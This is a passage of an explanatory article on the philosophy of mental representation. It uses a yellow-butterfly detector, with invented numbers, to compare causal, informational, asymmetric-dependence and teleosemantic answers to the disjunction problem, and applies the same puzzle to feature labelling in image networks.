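# The Yellow-Butterfly Detector: Do a Learned System's Internal States Mean What They Normally Respond To?

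## What is the yellow-butterfly case?

The yellow-butterfly case is a thought experiment about representation, the relation between a state inside a system and what that state stands for. An animal that eats yellow butterflies has a detector, a group of cells in its visual system that fires when one flies past. It has the detector because ancestors whose cells fired at butterflies caught more of them and left more offspring. The same cells, working normally, also fire at yellow leaves and scraps of yellow paper. The question is what the firing means. If it means "yellow butterfly", then firing at a leaf is a mistake. If it means "one of the things that set this detector off", then firing at a leaf is correct, and it is hard to see how the detector could ever be mistaken.

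Philosophers of mind have argued over cases like this since the 1980s, usually about frogs that snap at the wrong things or people who mistake a fox for a dog. The question also arises outside philosophy, because neuroscientists say that brain areas represent faces and computer scientists say that the layers of a neural network represent images, but they do not all mean the same thing by "represent". In *Use and usability*, a review by seven philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) doubt that any one concept of representation would satisfy even all of them. The butterfly case requires a fairly demanding concept, in which a representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it.

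Some invented numbers make the case easier to handle. Suppose an observer watches the animal in its home meadow over 10,000 moments, in each of which the detector either fires once or stays silent. It fires 1,000 times, 970 times at a yellow butterfly and 30 times at a yellow leaf coming down from a tree. It misses no butterfly, so in the 9,000 silent moments there was none to see. Butterflies are around in 9.7 per cent of all moments and in 97 per cent of the moments when the detector fires. That is a good detector. A wasted lunge at a leaf costs the animal little, and natural selection can easily keep a mechanism that wastes a few. (Baker and colleagues make a similar point about predators: a creature may do better with a state that errs towards false alarms, since running from nothing is much cheaper than failing to run.)

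Now someone moves the animal to a city park. The detector again fires 1,000 times, at 50 butterflies and 950 scraps of yellow paper. The share of firings caused by butterflies has dropped from 97 per cent to 5 per cent, but nothing inside the animal has changed. The detector would have fired at yellow paper in the meadow too if there had been any.

### What the firing could mean

The content of a representation is what has to be the case for the representation to be correct. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a belief that today is sunny, which is true on sunny days and false on other days. If the belief's content were instead that today is hot, its truth might change even though the weather stayed the same. A state misrepresents when it occurs while its content is false. Many philosophers think a state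 must be able to misrepresent in order to represent at all, so a state that no weather could make false would not be a belief about the weather.

The detector's firing could mean any of at least five things. The table counts the errors that each meaning would imply, assuming the animal can digest every yellow butterfly but not leaves or paper.

| If the firing means that ... | Errors in 1,000 firings, meadow | Errors in 1,000 firings, park |
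|---|---|---|
| a yellow butterfly is there | 30 | 950 |
| food is there | 30 | 950 |
| a yellow fluttering thing is there | 0 | 0 |
| a butterfly, a leaf or a scrap of paper is there | 0 | 0 |
| a certain pattern of light is on the retina | 0 | 0 |

Candidate contents with the same error count are still different, and a small change to the story can distinguish them. If 20 of the 50 butterflies in the park belong to a poisonous species, "food" gives 970 errors there, while "yellow butterfly" still gives 950. If a yellow ribbon tied to a fence flaps in the wind and sets off the detector, a yellow fluttering thing is present, but no butterfly, leaf or scrap of paper is. If an experimenter shines a flickering yellow light into the animal's eye, the pattern appears on the retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye, but nothing yellow is fluttering.

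The retinal pattern is a serious rival to the butterfly as the meaning of the detector's firing. Every butterfly, leaf or scrap that sets off the detector does so by way of such a pattern. *Causal Theories of Mental Content* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same question about a person who sees a dog. The projection of the dog on the retina causes the resulting thought just as much as the dog does, so why does the thought mean "dog"? If the detector's firing meant whatever accompanies it most reliably, it would mean the retinal pattern, which is present more often than butterflies are, in all 1,000 firings in the meadow and all 1,000 in the park. The same ambiguity arises in real neuroscience. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a darker one, and Baker and colleagues point out that such a cell could represent an edge in the image, a boundary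 between two objects, or a bit of texture.

The choice of meaning determines whether the paper firings are errors. Depending on that choice, the detector makes 950 mistakes during the afternoon in the park or none, and examining the paper more closely won't settle which. The choice also changes how we explain what happens to the animal. Suppose it goes hungry in the park. If the firing means "yellow butterfly", the animal goes hungry because it is wrong about what is in front of it 19 times out of 20. If the firing means "yellow fluttering thing", the animal is right every time but goes hungry because it lunges at yellow fluttering things in a place where most of them are paper. The second explanation isn't absurd, but it places the problem in what the animal does with the detector's output rather than in the detector.

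Baker and colleagues describe a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the image and at first reaches to the left for things that are on the right. The person's internal states carry just as much statistical information about the scene with the glasses as without them. Information alone therefore gives no reason to say that the visual system misrepresents where things are, although most people will find that the natural explanation.

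### Being about what is not there

If the firing means "yellow butterfly", then when a scrap of paper blows by and triggers it, the animal is in a state about a butterfly although no butterfly is present. This raises the question of how a state can be about something absent.

Mental states can be about things, and philosophers call this property intentionality. The entry *Intentionality* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the modern debate to Franz Brentano's *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). The passage relevant to the butterfly is in an appendix he added in 1911, where he compares thinking with ordinary relations. If one thing is larger than another, or causes it, both things exist. But when someone thinks of something, the thinker must exist, while the object of the thought "need not exist at all". Brentano wondered whether thinking of something was a real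 relation, and suggested calling it "quasi-relational".

(Readers often find this point already in the famous phrase of 1874, the "intentional inexistence" of an object. That is a misreading, as Crane argues in *Brentano’s concept of intentional inexistence*. The phrase meant that the object exists in the mental act itself, and Brentano did not introduce it to deal with unicorns.)

Brentano was writing about minds, and a few cells that fire at butterflies are far from being a mind, but his comparison shows where the difficulty lies. A scrap of paper caused the firing in the park. If the firing is about a butterfly, it is about something that is not there. This is possible because a state can be about something that doesn't exist, although nothing can be caused by something that doesn't exist. So whatever makes the firing mean "yellow butterfly", it cannot simply be the thing that caused that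 particular firing.

The state's meaning might still depend on its causes in general, but the detector's causal profile is different from its normal trigger. The causal profile is everything that does or would set the detector off, including butterflies, leaves, paper, ribbons and an electrode in the right place. The normal trigger is the one that explains why natural selection favoured the detector and kept it. Yellow butterflies are the obvious answer, though "food" and "yellow fluttering things" arguably describe the same history.

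A detector's normal trigger need not be its most frequent one. In the park, paper causes 95 per cent of the firings, but butterflies are still the normal trigger because no ancestor ever gained anything from firing at paper. The causal profile is also unchanged, since the detector was always disposed to fire at paper, and only the mix of things that actually set it off is new. The detector makes no errors in the park if its content is read off the causal profile, but it makes 950 if the content is read off the normal trigger and that trigger is described as butterflies.

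### The disjunction problem

The causal profile looks like the better place to start, because an experimenter can measure it, at least in part, without knowing anything about the animal's ancestors. The simplest theory based on it is what the American philosopher Jerry Fodor called the "crude causal theory". As Cummins puts it in *Covariance II*, a book chapter on Fodor's views, the theory holds that a type of symbol expresses the property whose instances reliably cause it. Cummins notes two immediate problems for a symbol that is supposed to mean "cat": some things that are not cats cause it, and some cats fail to cause it. The butterfly case raises only the first problem, because the detector misses no butterfly in the meadow.

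Suppose anything that causes the detector to fire belongs in the content of the firing. Butterflies cause it to fire, so "butterfly" belongs in the content. If a leaf also causes it to fire, "leaf" belongs there too, and the firing means "butterfly or leaf". The firing at the leaf is not an error, because a leaf is there. The same applies to the scrap of paper. In general, let *C* be the set of everything that causes the firing, and let the content be "some member of *C* is present". Every firing is caused by a member of *C*, so the content is true whenever the detector fires.

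If a state means whatever causes it, then it means "A or B" and can never be wrong. This is called the disjunction problem, because logicians call a statement of the form "A or B" a disjunction. Its best-known form comes from Fodor (1984), *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, a paper on the causal theories that Dennis Stampe and Fred Dretske had developed at the University of Wisconsin. The underlying argument is that if a state of affairs causes a representation, that state of affairs obtains, so if it is also what would make the representation true, the representation is true. A theory that picks truth conditions from among causes therefore assigns them only when they are already satisfied. Fodor did not call the argument decisive, and he thought some kind of causal theory was still the best hope, but he complained that nobody at Wisconsin had yet found a way around the argument.

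Similar cases can arise in the brain. People sometimes see a face in an electrical outlet. Baker and colleagues suppose, for the sake of argument, that a brain area that responds to faces responds in the same way to outlets, although the study they draw on found differences. If we consider only the information the area's response carries, the area correctly detects "faces or outlets", and a person who sees a face in an outlet has misrepresented nothing.

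The problem with calling it a butterfly-or-leaf-or-paper detector is that the list has no natural end. If the list includes only things that have actually set the detector off, then the firing meant "butterfly or leaf" until the first scrap of paper blew past, and has meant something else since, although nothing in the animal changed. If the list also covers everything that would set the detector off, it includes the ribbon, the electrode and countless things nobody has thought of, so nobody could write down the full content.

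The problem can also arise when nobody makes a mistake. Someone who is asked what comes out of a chrysalis will think of a butterfly. The question causes the thought, but the thought does not mean "butterfly or question about a chrysalis". The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a similar example, a question about what sort of animal is named Fido, and its *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* conclude that the disjunction problem can arise where no belief is false. Identifying errors is one part of what a theory of content has to do, which is to separate the causes that determine what a state means from those that merely bring it about.

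### The same case in an image network

The same puzzle arises for artificial detectors. An image network is a program that takes in a photograph as a list of numbers for the brightness and colour of each dot and outputs a label such as "butterfly" or "dog". Layers of simple units connect the input to the output, and researchers call these units neurons by a loose analogy with the brain. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a number called its activation. A high activation corresponds to a cell firing.

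The network's weights are set by training. A program runs the network on thousands of photographs that people have labelled, measures how far each output is from the right label, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. After enough rounds, the network does well on new photographs too, and some of its units turn out to respond to recognisable things.

A feature is a neuron, or a direction in the network's activations, that researchers treat as standing for one thing. A direction assigns a weight to each neuron, and the strength of the feature is the sum of each neuron's activation times its weight. For example, if three neurons have activations of 2, 0 and 1 and weights of 0.8, 0 and 0.6, the strength of the feature is 2 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2.

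Suppose a trained network has a butterfly feature that fires when its strength passes some threshold. On 10,000 training photographs it fires 1,000 times, on all 970 that show a yellow butterfly and on 30 that show a yellow leaf. Then someone runs the network on photographs from a city, and the feature fires on 50 butterflies and 950 scraps of yellow paper. These numbers are invented, as the animal's were. The weights have not changed, and the program has no bug.

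Most of the candidate contents carry over to the network. The pattern on the retina becomes a pattern of pixels in the photograph. "Food" has no exact counterpart because the network doesn't eat, but "photograph that people would label 'butterfly'" comes close, because training favoured matching the label. If the labellers mistook some yellow moths for butterflies, this content would cover photographs of those moths and "yellow butterfly" would not, much as the poisonous species separated "food" from "yellow butterfly" in the animal's case.

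A researcher who finds the feature will probably label it "yellow butterfly", but that doesn't settle whether the feature has content of its own, which the label could get wrong. The sign "%" means "per cent" because people have agreed to use it that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on causal theories calls such meaning derived, and contrasts it with the meaning of thoughts, which is supposed to need no agreement. The researcher's label has derived meaning too. Much work in computer science can leave open whether the feature also has its own content. In the broadest usage that Baker and colleagues describe, anything the network computes from a photograph represents the photograph, so long as it varies with the input. That usage is enough for many kinds of measurement, but it doesn't allow for misrepresentation.

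Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, need an answer. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue for such researchers, Wentworth and Petersen imagine a neural state that correlates closely with pictures of the actress Halle Berry and then fires at a picture of an impersonator. If causes and statistical information alone determine what the state means, it means "Halle Berry, or Halle Berry impersonator", and the firing is not a mistake, even though one wants to call it one. With the butterfly feature, the same choice between meanings decides what the researcher should correct. If the feature means "yellow butterfly", the label is right and the feature has misfired on 950 photographs. If it means something wide enough to cover paper, the firings are correct and the researcher needs a new label.

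## Why can't a state simply mean whatever sets it off?

Philosophers have a good reason to explain what a state means by what causes it. Suppose Judy has an identical twin, Trudy, and someone takes Judy's photograph. The photograph looks just as much like Trudy, so resemblance can't make it a picture of Judy. It is a picture of Judy because she was in front of the camera. Stampe used this example in a 1977 paper that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, laid much of the groundwork for later causal theories. Causes are also ordinary physical facts, so a causal theory doesn't have to assume that anything already has meaning. In *Information and Content*, Cohen makes this a condition of success for such theories, which may not explain what one state is about by relying on what another state is about. Several causal theories break that condition.

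On the crude causal theory, a state means whatever reliably causes it. The word "reliably" doesn't exclude leaves, even if they set off the detector less reliably than butterflies do. Cummins argues in *Covariance II* that any cause becomes reliable once we describe it in enough detail. Even if only one leaf in ten sets off the detector, a birch leaf spinning down at close range in low sun may do it every time. The firing then means "butterfly, or birch leaf spinning down at close range in low sun". Every leaf that ever sets off the detector fits some description like this.

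Later causal theories are attempts to explain why the state means the butterfly and not the leaf, using only facts about what causes, or would cause, the detector to fire.

### Information

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske replaced causes with information. On his definition, a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* when

P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1,

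where *k* is whatever the receiver already knows. Cohen stresses that a law has to stand behind this probability. A thermometer in one room carries no information about another room that happens to be equally warm, because heating the other room would not change the reading.

In the meadow, the probability that a butterfly is present when the detector fires is 0.97. That is less than 1, so by Dretske's definition the firing does not carry the information that there is a butterfly. The probability of "butterfly or leaf" is 1. Paper arguably belongs on the list too, since the connection has to be lawful, although no paper ever blew through the meadow. The definition therefore makes error impossible, as the crude theory did. It is also too strict for hardly anything to meet. Eliasmith (2005), in *A New Perspective on Representational Problems*, objects that experimenters never get exactly 1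 when they measure such probabilities in real neurons.

A signal carries too much information for all of it to be the signal's meaning, so Dretske proposed a way to pick out one piece. The sound of a doorbell carries the information that the bell is ringing and that someone is pressing the button, but a person can believe one without the other. He called one piece of information nested in another if the other carries it, and he took a signal's content to be the piece not nested in any other. The problem, Cohen points out, is that if a law of nature makes two conditions always occur together, each is nested in the other, and the rule excludes both. For example, if a certain pattern appears on the animal's retina whenever something yellow flutters in view, and never otherwise, the firing can mean neither the pattern nor the yellow fluttering thing.

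Certainty is easy to give up, because information also comes in degrees. Mutual information measures how much, on average, learning about one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about one toss of a fair coin. An observer who knows only that the detector fires in a tenth of all moments starts with an uncertainty of

0.1 × log₂(10) + 0.9 × log₂(10/9) ≈ 0.469 bits.

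Now someone tells the observer, moment by moment, whether a butterfly is there. The detector always fires when there is one, but when there isn't, the observer still has a little doubt, because the detector fires in 30 of the 9,030 moments without a butterfly. That doubt averages 0.029 bits over all moments, so the firing and "butterfly" share 0.469 − 0.029 = 0.440 bits of information. If the observer learns instead whether either a butterfly or a leaf is there, no doubt remains, provided that every leaf in view sets off the detector. The firing and "butterfly or leaf" then share the full 0.469 bits. If the firing means whatever it shares the most information with, it means "butterfly or leaf".

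Fodor argued in 1984 that the disjunction must always win this way, because a state correlates better with "A or B" than with A alone. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, show that this depends on what "correlates" means. Given that the detector fires, "butterfly or leaf" is always at least as probable as "butterfly". But mutual information also depends on the moments when the detector stays silent. Suppose 300 leaves fall in the meadow and only 30 set off the detector. "Butterfly or leaf" is then true in 270 moments when nothing fires, and its mutual information with the firing drops to 0.37 bits, below the 0.44 for "butterfly". The two are equal at about 50 ignored leaves. So a purely statistical theory can allow for error, and Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, defend a simple version in which a belief's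 content need only be positively correlated with the belief.

That improves on the crude theory, but it doesn't show that the state means "butterfly". If the 270 ignored leaves dropped straight down and the other 30 fluttered, then "a yellow fluttering thing is there" still shares the full 0.469 bits with the firing, as does the pattern on the retina. It is hard to rule out such nearer links in the causal chain, and philosophers call this the distality problem.

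Roche and Sober tested eight basic theories that use only probabilities, along with 240 combinations of them. On most of the eight, if each link in a causal chain affects the state only through the next link, the link nearest the state scores highest. One theory, which identifies the content with whatever is most probable given the state, can avoid that result, but a disjunction such as "butterfly or leaf" always scores highest on it. None of the theories or combinations solves both problems. Roche and Sober did find a formula that can solve both, which subtracts the square of a condition's ordinary probability from the square of its probability given the state. They admit that it looks strange and that it fails when both causes make the state more likely, as butterflies and leaves do. In the original meadow, it gives 0.93 to "butterfly" and 0.99 to "butterfly or leaf".

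### Ideal conditions and the learning period

A different approach counts only some of a state's causes toward its meaning. A tree usually adds one ring a year, so a stump with twelve rings belonged to a twelve-year-old tree. In a very bad year a tree may add no ring, and then the count is wrong. Stampe proposed that a state's meaning depends on what would cause it under normal or ideal conditions. A state then means "dog" if dogs, and nothing else, would cause it in good light, at close range and with nothing in the way. A fox seen through fog may also cause the state, but this counts as a mistake because fog is not an ideal condition.

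Appealing to ideal conditions works better for some perceivers than for others. A person who mistakes a leaf for a butterfly at dusk will see the difference at noon. But the butterfly detector is working normally when it fires at a leaf, and if it responds to nothing finer than yellow flutter, better light won't help. The ideal conditions would have to exclude leaves, and it is hard to see why a meadow without leaves is ideal unless we have already decided that the detector is for butterflies. Cohen gives the example of looking through a microscope, which is ideal for finding out whether there is a paramecium (a single-celled organism) in the room but hopeless for an aardvark. Which conditions are ideal depends on what the state means, so we can't use them to explain what it means.

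The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two more of Fodor's objections. First, even if only dogs cause a state in good light, the state might mean "dog in good light". Second, if it does mean "dog" in good light, we still need to explain why it also means "dog" in the dark, where foxes cause it too. A defender could reply that normal conditions are those in which the detector did what it was selected to do. That may well be the best reply, but it brings in selected function, so the account no longer relies on the causal profile alone.

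Dretske allowed for error by letting only the causes present during a learning period determine what a state means. During that period, he wrote, "special care is taken" to ensure that the signals carry the right information. Once the state has acquired its content, other things can set it off, and those later occurrences are false. The butterfly detector never learned anything, and Cohen notes that a learning period doesn't help with innate states. But Dretske's account would apply if the animal were born with a rough detector and tuned it in its first weeks, while a parent chased yellow butterflies out of the grass. If the first leaf fell the day after this period ended and set off the detector, the account would count that firing as false.

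Fodor objected to calling that firing a mistake, because the detector would also have fired if the leaf had come down one day earlier, during the lessons. The young animal therefore learned to respond to "butterfly or leaf" just as much as to "butterfly". We can't settle the matter by saying that the parent meant to teach it about butterflies and not leaves, because a theory of content may not start from thoughts that already have content.

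Dretske could insist that only what actually happened during the lessons counts, and no leaf fell. This avoids the objection but makes the content a matter of luck. If each firing has a 3 per cent chance of being due to a leaf, as in the meadow, the chance of 100 firings without a leaf is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Most young animals would end up with a detector that means "butterfly or leaf", and a few with exactly the same cells would have one that means "butterfly". One could say that only a period without errors counts as learning, but Cummins replies that there may then be no learning at all, since animals seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it. Cohen adds the case of a child who learns the word "aardvark" entirely from picture books. The word means aardvarks, even though the child saw only pictures while learning it.

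The philosopher Jesse Prinz shortened the learning period to a single event. On his account, a concept is about something only if that thing first caused it and also causes it in all nearby possible situations. Artiga (2012), in *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content*, considers someone whose first "crocodile" was actually a caiman, a smaller relative. If the first cause fixes the content, that person has been wrong about every crocodile since. A young animal whose detector first fired at a leaf would likewise be wrong about every butterfly it ate afterwards.

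### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution leaves history out. He noticed that mistakes seem to depend on correct uses in a way that correct uses do not depend on mistakes. A fox on a dark night makes someone think "dog" only because dogs make that person think "dog", and the fox looks like one. If dogs had no such effect, foxes wouldn't either. But if the person learned to recognise foxes, dogs would still have their effect. Applied to the detector, his theory is that the firing means "yellow butterfly" if three conditions hold:

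1. It is a law that yellow butterflies cause the firing.
2. If anything else causes the firing, it does so only because butterflies do, and butterflies do not cause the firing because that other thing does.
3. The dependence in condition 2 holds at one time. If the link from butterflies to the firing broke now, the other links would break now as well.

Fodor included the third condition because of cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes the dog's mouth water only because food did so first, but nobody thinks the watering mouth means "food". The bell's effect depends on food through the dog's past, and Fodor did not want that kind of dependence to count.

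Does the asymmetry hold for a detector that responds only to yellow flutter? Cummins worked through a case with the same structure, using mice and shrews, which look like mice. The butterfly case has three links that could be broken: butterflies produce yellow flutter, leaves produce yellow flutter, and yellow flutter makes the detector fire.

| What changes | Do butterflies still set it off? | Do leaves still set it off? |
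|---|---|---|
| The cells stop responding to yellow flutter | No | No |
| Butterflies turn white | No | Yes |
| Leaves turn red instead of yellow | Yes | No |

Fodor's account requires that leaves stop setting off the detector whenever butterflies stop, but in the second row butterflies stop and leaves don't. Neither link depends on the other more than the reverse. An asymmetry appears only if one compares the first row with the third, where the butterfly link breaks inside the animal but the leaf link breaks out in the trees. Cummins concedes that he has no knockdown argument against evaluating the two cases by different rules, but he doubts that the result would still explain anything.

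"Yellow fluttering thing" passes Fodor's test against both butterflies and leaves. If yellow flutter stopped setting off the detector, butterflies and leaves would stop too, but yellow flutter would still set it off if butterflies turned white. By the same reasoning, though, the retinal pattern is more basic still, since yellow flutter sets off the detector only through that pattern. One could reply that there are many patterns, one for each angle and distance, and that yellow flutter would still set off the detector without any one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this reply makes things worse, because then no single link is basic and the theory assigns no content at all. Electrodes are another problem, because an electrode would make the cells fire whether or not butterflies did, which violates the second condition for practically any state in any brain.

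Fodor's idea is more convincing for a person who collects butterflies. She sometimes mistakes a leaf for a butterfly, but she can learn the difference, and then she will stop responding to leaves and go on responding to butterflies. Her dispositions are therefore asymmetric. But she stops responding to leaves because she was looking for butterflies, so the asymmetry seems to come from what her thought already means. A collector of yellow leaves who kept mistaking butterflies for leaves would show the opposite asymmetry. The detector has no such interests and can't learn, and it is disposed to respond to leaves and butterflies alike.

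Still, in one sense leaves set off the detector only because butterflies do. If butterflies had never set it off, the animal's ancestors would have gained nothing from it, and it would not exist now. Its existence does not depend on leaves in the same way. This is a real asymmetry between the normal trigger and the detector's other causes, but it lies in the past, and Fodor's third condition excludes it.

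### The most efficient cause

Something may set off a detector often because it is common, or because nearly every encounter with it sets the detector off. On Rupert's 1999 "best test" theory, a mental term refers to the natural kind whose members are most efficient at causing it over the individual's actual life, not the kind that causes it most often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an imaginary record in which one kind causes a term on four of six encounters, another on three of three, and a third on one of four. The term refers to the second kind, although the first caused it more often.

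This theory handles the butterfly detector quite well. In the meadow, where the detector ignores 270 of 300 leaves, butterflies have an efficiency of 100 per cent and leaves 10 per cent. "Butterfly or leaf" has an efficiency of 1,000 in 1,270, or 79 per cent, which is still lower than that of butterflies alone. If the animal moves to the park, where 9,500 scraps of paper blow about and 950 of them flutter enough to set off the detector, paper causes 19 of every 20 firings, but its efficiency is only 10 per cent. The firing therefore still means "butterfly", and the detector makes 950 mistakes. No other purely causal theory comes so close to the answer most people would give.

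The result depends on some scraps of paper going unnoticed. If all the paper in the park flutters, its efficiency rises to 100 per cent and it ties with butterflies. Rupert allows for ties and takes the term to have a truly disjunctive meaning in such cases, here "butterfly or paper". Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, object that this leaves no difference between a state that means two things and a state that means one thing and is regularly wrong. Rupert could exclude paper because it is not a natural kind. But he would then need a reason to exclude the retinal pattern, whose efficiency is also 100 per cent, and Artiga and Sebastián argue that his rather generous notion of a natural kind would probably include it.

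The most efficient cause of a state can also be the wrong candidate for its meaning. The dronefly, a harmless insect, has evolved to look and fly like a honeybee, and predators avoid both. Artiga and Sebastián suggest that honeybees might evolve to look less like the typical honeybee as their imitators spread, so that a predator's "bee" state would respond more dependably to droneflies than to bees. On Rupert's theory, the state would then mean "dronefly". Rupert seems willing to accept such conclusions, but they make it mysterious why a predator refuses food that it correctly identifies as harmless.

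The same reversal can happen in the park. Suppose soot dulls the butterflies' wings, so that the detector fires at only 50 of 60. Suppose also that the other yellow things there are ginkgo leaves, which do belong to a natural kind, and that they set it off 950 times out of 1,000. Butterflies now have an efficiency of 83 per cent and ginkgo leaves 95 per cent. The animal from the meadow would still have a butterfly detector, because over its whole life butterflies have set it off 1,020 times out of 1,030. But its offspring, born in the park with the same cells, would have a ginkgo-leaf detector.

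Usher (2001) added a second comparison. On his theory, a state represents butterflies if butterflies make that state more likely than anything else does, and if butterflies are more likely to be present when the animal is in that state than when it is in any other. This second condition explains why a general "insect" state doesn't mean "butterfly", even if butterflies are the insects most likely to cause it. But it allows only one state to represent a given thing. If the animal has a detector behind each eye and the left one is slightly better, the right one can't represent butterflies. Artiga and Sebastián raise this objection with the example of sight and hearing, which can both track the path of the same moving object.

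Eliasmith's version separates what a neural response means from what it refers to, which the crude theory does not distinguish. According to Eliasmith, the content of a response depends on the causes with which it has the highest statistical dependence "under all stimulus conditions", while what it refers to on one occasion depends on the conditions of that occasion. His example is H1, a blowfly neuron that responds to the speed of things moving across the fly's view. If an experimenter flashes a series of still lights in quick succession, the neuron responds as if something were moving. The response refers to the flashes, but it means that something is moving at a certain speed, which is false. Similarly, one could say that a firing in the park refers to a scrap of paper and wrongly represents it as a butterfly.

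Whether it classes the paper as a butterfly depends on what "all stimulus conditions" covers. The table gives the mutual information between the detector's firing and each candidate, assuming that the observer watches for 10,000 moments in each place and that every leaf and scrap of paper in view sets off the detector.

| Candidate content | Meadow | Park | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly | 0.44 bits | 0.02 bits | 0.19 bits |
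| Scrap of paper | 0 bits | 0.42 bits | 0.18 bits |
| Butterfly, leaf or paper | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |

The long disjunction wins everywhere. Even if we set it aside, "butterfly" leads by a hair over the two periods together, and a second period in the park would put paper ahead by 0.25 bits to 0.13. The firing would have changed its meaning that afternoon, although nothing had changed in the animal. Artiga and Sebastián complain that on such theories one could change what a frog's state means "by simply killing some bees". (The complaint does not really apply to efficiency, since the share of butterflies that set off the detector is the same whether there are fifty of them or five thousand. It does apply to any measure averaged over everything the animal meets.)

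Eliasmith knows that the numbers depend on how often each stimulus occurs. Showing a neuron the same thing over and over gives a misleading picture, so he recommends using the frequencies found in nature. But it isn't obvious which frequencies those are for the animal in the park, which now lives among paper. If the meadow is its natural environment, that is presumably because its ancestors lived there and its detector took shape there, so the answer again depends on the past.

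### What causes can settle

The causal profile still rules out many possible meanings. If no bird has ever set off the detector or ever would, its firing doesn't mean "bird". The profile also explains the animal's behaviour moment by moment, since anyone who knows that the detector responds to yellow flutter can predict every lunge in the meadow and the park. For these reasons, neuroscientists measure such profiles, and researchers who label a network's features by correlation do something similar.

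A causal theorist can also defend a content that allows for some error. "A yellow fluttering thing is there" fits the meadow and the park equally well, and it is false when an experimenter shines a flickering light into the animal's eye. The theorist must then explain why the animal's state doesn't mean the retinal pattern instead, and Dretske offered a partial answer in 1986. Some bacteria steer by tiny internal magnets, which lead them down to water without oxygen. He imagined one that also had a temperature sensor, so that either the magnets or the sensor could switch on the same steering state. As Cummins explains, neither the magnetic field nor the temperature matches that state, but the direction of oxygen-free water does. If the creature can keep learning new signs of that water, no fixed list of nearer causes can replace it as the content. For the same reason, an animal that could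 also hear or smell its prey would have a state about something outside its body. A simple detector with one kind of input would not, and the argument doesn't exclude leaves from the content in either case.

Causation also doesn't explain why the firing represents anything. Every effect carries information about its causes, but Artiga and Sebastián point out that we don't want to call every effect a representation. They would keep information as part of a theory and add function to it. Function seems to be what the butterfly detector's case requires, because measuring what sets the detector off can't show that butterflies fed the animal's ancestors and leaves did not.

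## What makes one trigger the normal one?

Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which content depends on selected function. A part's selected function is the effect that explains, through past selection, why the part exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise at every beat, but its function is to pump, because animals whose hearts pumped blood lived to have young that inherited hearts, while the noise made no difference. These theories treat a detector in much the same way, with firing at butterflies corresponding to the pumping and firing at leaves to the noise.

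According to the American philosopher Ruth Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, a thing has a certain function, roughly, if it is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier things that actually performed that function, and if it exists partly because they did. The thing itself need not be able to perform it. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function, and a can opener that opens no can is a defective can opener. A piece of driftwood shaped like an oar is not a defective oar, because it isn't an oar. (The definition has a strange consequence too: an exact double of a living animal that came together by accident would have no functions at all.)

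We must also decide how far back the history should go. The forelimbs of a penguin's distant ancestors evolved for flight, but nobody thinks a penguin's flippers are defective because they can't be used to fly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers therefore count only recent selection.

### Selection of and selection for

Natural selection can favour animals that have a trait without favouring them because of it. In every ancestor, a detector that fired at butterflies would also have fired at paper, so selection favoured animals whose detectors fire at paper. It doesn't follow that paper is as much the normal trigger as butterflies are.

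According to Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, there is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait if organisms that have it do better on average than those that lack it, whatever the reason. Sober's best-known illustration is a child's toy, which Artiga (2011) describes in detail in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*. The toy is a cylinder with three levels, separated by two layers with holes, and the holes in the upper layer are bigger. A child puts in small red balls, medium blue ones and large yellow ones, and shakes it. All the balls that reach the bottom are small and red, so there has been selection of red balls. But there has been selection only for smallness, because a small green ball would also have reached the bottom and a large red one would not.

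Fodor came to doubt that nature contains any such difference. In a book with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, he argued that if two traits always occur together in a population, there cannot be selection for one and not the other, because natural selection has no mind to tell them apart. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies that "selection for" describes a causal relation, and that a mindless process can have one cause rather than another. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that we can find out whether the whisky or the ice makes a drinker tipsy by leaving out one and then the other. A biologist could do the same with hearts by stopping the pumping but not the noise in some animals, and muffling the noise in others.

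We can imagine the same kind of experiment for the detector, with animals in two enclosures, one containing yellow butterflies and the other scraps of yellow paper. Only half the animals in each enclosure have the cells. Among the butterflies, animals with the cells eat better and raise more young than those without. Among the paper, those with the cells do slightly worse, because every lunge uses energy. If the animals' ancestors lived in conditions like these, there was selection for firing at butterflies but only selection of firing at paper.

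That excludes the paper, but it leaves several candidates. The butterflies in the first enclosure are also food and yellow fluttering things. Many defenders of teleosemantics have tried to choose between such descriptions by asking what would have evolved if only some of them had been true of the butterflies. They argue that if butterflies had been white, the ancestors would have evolved a detector for white flutter, so the detector is really for butterflies. Artiga objects that Sober's distinction does not support this reasoning, and reports a worrying consequence that critics have drawn from it. If butterflies had done nothing for the animals' fitness, no butterfly detector would have evolved. By the same reasoning, then, the firing means "something that enhances fitness is here", and so does every other state in every animal. A theory of content therefore has to consider what the animal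 does with the firing, as well as why the cells exist.

### From the lunge back to the butterfly

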